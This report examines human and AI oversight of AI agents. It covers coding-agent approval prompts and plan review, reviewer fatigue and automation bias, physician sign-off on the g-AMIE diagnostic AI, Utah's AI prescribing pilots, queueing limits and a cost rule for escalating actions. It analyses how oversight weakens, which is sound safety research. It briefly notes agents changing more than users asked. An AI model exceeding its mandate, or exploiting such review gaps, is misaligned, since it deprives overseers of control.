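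Sometimes even careful reading doesn't help, because the approval prompt leaves out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and counts the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these. The prompt was uninformative in 31, usually because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files.

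Poor review of permission requests predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies from 2010 to 2013 in which few people read or understood phone apps' permission screens, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. How well a warning worked depended strongly on its design. Agents' actions are harder to review because the information needed to judge an action may be in earlier steps.

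### Plans compared with single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, and the number of choices in a plan could explain the whole gap. If a plan held 16 independent choices, and users objected to each as rarely as they refuse a single request, they would reject

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of plans without paying any extra attention.

There are better reasons to have people review plans. In the survey, developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal many of the more common problems before any work starts, and users know better than any reviewer what they wanted. Reading plans is also a better use of their time, since answering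 fifty prompts at six seconds each takes five minutes, which is enough to read one plan properly.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* by He, Kim and colleagues (2026) describes how thirteen volunteers from an industrial research lab corrected plans for several agents. The plans, drawn as diagrams of linked steps, could contain errors, and the volunteers had to fix each one and get the right answer. Ten preferred to inspect and clean up the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to fix. Most gave written instructions for broad changes and made small ones by hand, though the planner might break something else while following an instruction.

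Participants who reviewed plans also showed fatigue. As the sessions went on, they trusted the system's editing help more and checked less, until some accepted plausible results without verifying them. The study was small. Its participants were unusually familiar with language models, so other users might check even less.

A person's correction can also fail to fix the plan. In a separate test, He and colleagues gave a planner feedback on faulty plans for maths problems. When the planner rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the revised plans produced the right answer, compared with 54.5% when it saw and rewrote only the part in question. A user who corrects one step should therefore check the complete revised plan before approving it.

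Approving a plan is only one way to supervise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning together, watching in real time and reviewing afterwards. A sensible division is for the person to set the limits and approve the plan while the AI reviewer checks individual actions, because the planner may depart from even a good plan. Nobody has yet compared this division directly with the alternatives.

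### A diagnostic AI with a physician's sign-off

Medicine offers a test of people who expect to take responsibility for each decision and have time to make it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a system called g-AMIE at Google. It works in this order:

1. A dialogue agent questions the patient by text about symptoms and history.
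2. A guardrail agent screens each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient, the system rewrites it, up to three times per turn.
3. A third agent writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the note and the conversation, edits what needs changing, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

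The guardrail agent is a reviewer whose objections lead to an amended reply, while the physician can both veto and amend. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories from the same actors under the same ban on advice. The overseeing physicians did not know who or what had written each note, and other physicians graded the results.

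| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Patient messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Scenarios in which the physician's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The physicians still reviewed the notes critically, judging that 40% of sections needed edits that were likely to matter clinically.

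Yet their edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses did more harm than good. Of the 60 diagnoses, 4 got better, 43 stayed about as good and 13 got worse. This resembles Fuad Ali's experiments, in which a reviewer with the power to replace decisions spoiled good ones. In this study, the reviewer was an experienced physician and the proposals were mostly good. Independent graders rated the physician's final decision as appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. The edits did make the notes somewhat more complete, and a common edit added that a patient might need more urgent care, which seems valuable.

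Vedadi and colleagues caution that the set-up does not match real clinical practice and probably underestimates clinicians, who were using an unfamiliar interface to assess patient actors by text. The physicians might also matter most in rare, dangerous cases, and 60 scenarios are too few to measure that. But the study shows that a person overriding the system needs to be better than it at the particular thing they change, as well as paying close attention.

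### Utah's prescribing pilots

The US state of Utah is trying a different approach, in which physicians begin by approving everything and then gradually step back. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot by the company Nolla Health, running until October 2027, that lets an AI prescribe acne treatments to adults. Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion, have similar agreements for renewing existing prescriptions:

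| Pilot | Physician approves before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, acne treatments | 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | A weekly sample |
| Doctronic, about 190 common medicines | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 | The AI calls a clinician when its rules require it |
| Legion, psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | A monthly random sample |

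The physician can veto a prescription only in the first stage and can only correct it after that. This limit is easier to defend for acne than for blood pressure, because Nolla's system can choose only among pre-approved skin treatments and does not handle severe cases. Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm its system causes.

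Small samples provide little evidence about rare harm. If none of the first 100 prescriptions is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, since at that rate the chance of seeing no harmful prescriptions is roughly 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time would still pass it about one time in eight, which is a reason for having the second threshold.

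High agreement is also ambiguous. It can mean that the AI is good or that the physician is inattentive, because a physician who sees the AI's proposal first may accept it out of automation bias. Nolla says clinicians agreed with over 96% of its system's recommendations, and Doctronic reports 97%. Claude Code users also approve 97% of permission prompts. A stronger test would have physicians decide some cases before seeing the AI's answer, or would plant a few wrong prescriptions in the first stage.

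Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot has moved slowly. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for its immediate suspension, arguing that patients who renew without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the system had to prove consistently safe before that changed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, no disagreement between the AI and clinicians had been worse than moderate, but there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September.

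### How a queue builds up

Even a reliable reviewer has limited time, and delays grow sharply as that limit approaches. Suppose one person can review 60 requests an hour. Requests arrive at random, and some take longer to judge than others. In the standard model of such a queue, if the person can handle *μ* requests an hour and *λ* arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours.

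| Requests per hour | Share of the person's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour | 59 |

The review takes one minute on average in every row, and the rest is waiting. Going from 50 to 57 requests an hour adds 14% to the work but more than triples the delay. At 60 an hour, the queue grows without limit.

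A person with 19 requests outstanding will be tempted to skim. If requests arrive at 57 an hour, speeding up from 60 to 75 decisions an hour would cut the average delay from 20 minutes to just over 3, while taking only 12 seconds off each decision. The reviewer would see the shorter delay immediately but would not see any extra problems they missed.

Sending the reviewer fewer requests also shortens the delay, without rushing the reviews. If software could settle 7 of the 57 requests, the delay would fall from 20 minutes to 6. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, this person would have needed 12 hours to review the 720 requests that went to the AI reviewer, but only 3 minutes for the 3 that ended with a question to the user.

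### Deciding what to send to a person

Asking a person is worthwhile if the harm they are likely to prevent exceeds the cost of asking. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it runs, *h* the chance that the person stops it, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Leaving aside harmless actions that the person refuses by mistake, the software should ask when

*p h L* > *c*.

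Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, suggests costs of 1 for a needless interruption, 5 for running an action that should have had approval, and 50 for running one that should never run. With these costs, the rule gives:

| Chance that the person stops a harmful action | Ask about a possible loss of 50 if the chance of harm exceeds | Ask about a possible loss of 5 if the chance of harm exceeds |
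|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 20% |
| 60% | 3% | 33% |
| 13.6% | 15% | Never |
| 5% | 40% | Never |

Someone as inattentive as Anthropic's average tester should see only requests with high stakes and a substantial chance of harm. For the rest, the software has to allow the action, refuse it or leave it to the AI reviewer. If an action could be catastrophic and the person rarely catches such actions, it may be better for the software to refuse it than to ask them.

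*L* is larger when an action can't be undone. If the user can undo a deletion in minutes, the risk of a mistake rarely justifies a prompt, but the same risk of accidentally publishing a password justifies asking the user first or banning the action outright.

Asking too often also lowers *h*. Turan simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions, two thirds of which needed approval or should never have run. The simulated person judges perfectly up to a certain number of requests, then gets 2 percentage points less accurate with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. If that number is 25, the person has a 60% chance of catching a harmful action at the 45th request.

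| Requests before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to send | Harmful actions that get through at that share | Harmful actions that get through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything for human review is less safe in each case. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that the work involved no human reviewers, so the percentages are not estimates for a real team. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early on, which suggests that a real person may start far from perfect.

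Uncertainty alone is a poor reason for a reviewer to ask the user, who may know no more than it does. Users can rarely say what an unfamiliar script will do, and running it in a sandbox would be a better way to find out. They do know what they meant by an ambiguous phrase such as "old branches". In the survey, 57% of developers wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, which is when only the user has the answer, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, where the stakes are high.

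Some cases are serious enough to go to a person whatever the software estimates. Legion's system must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. A coding team could write a similar list for production databases and credentials. In the branch example, the software could send the user one question before deleting anything, listing the branches on the server, who last worked on each and which have unmerged changes. The user would then make one decision they understand instead of approving a series of commands.
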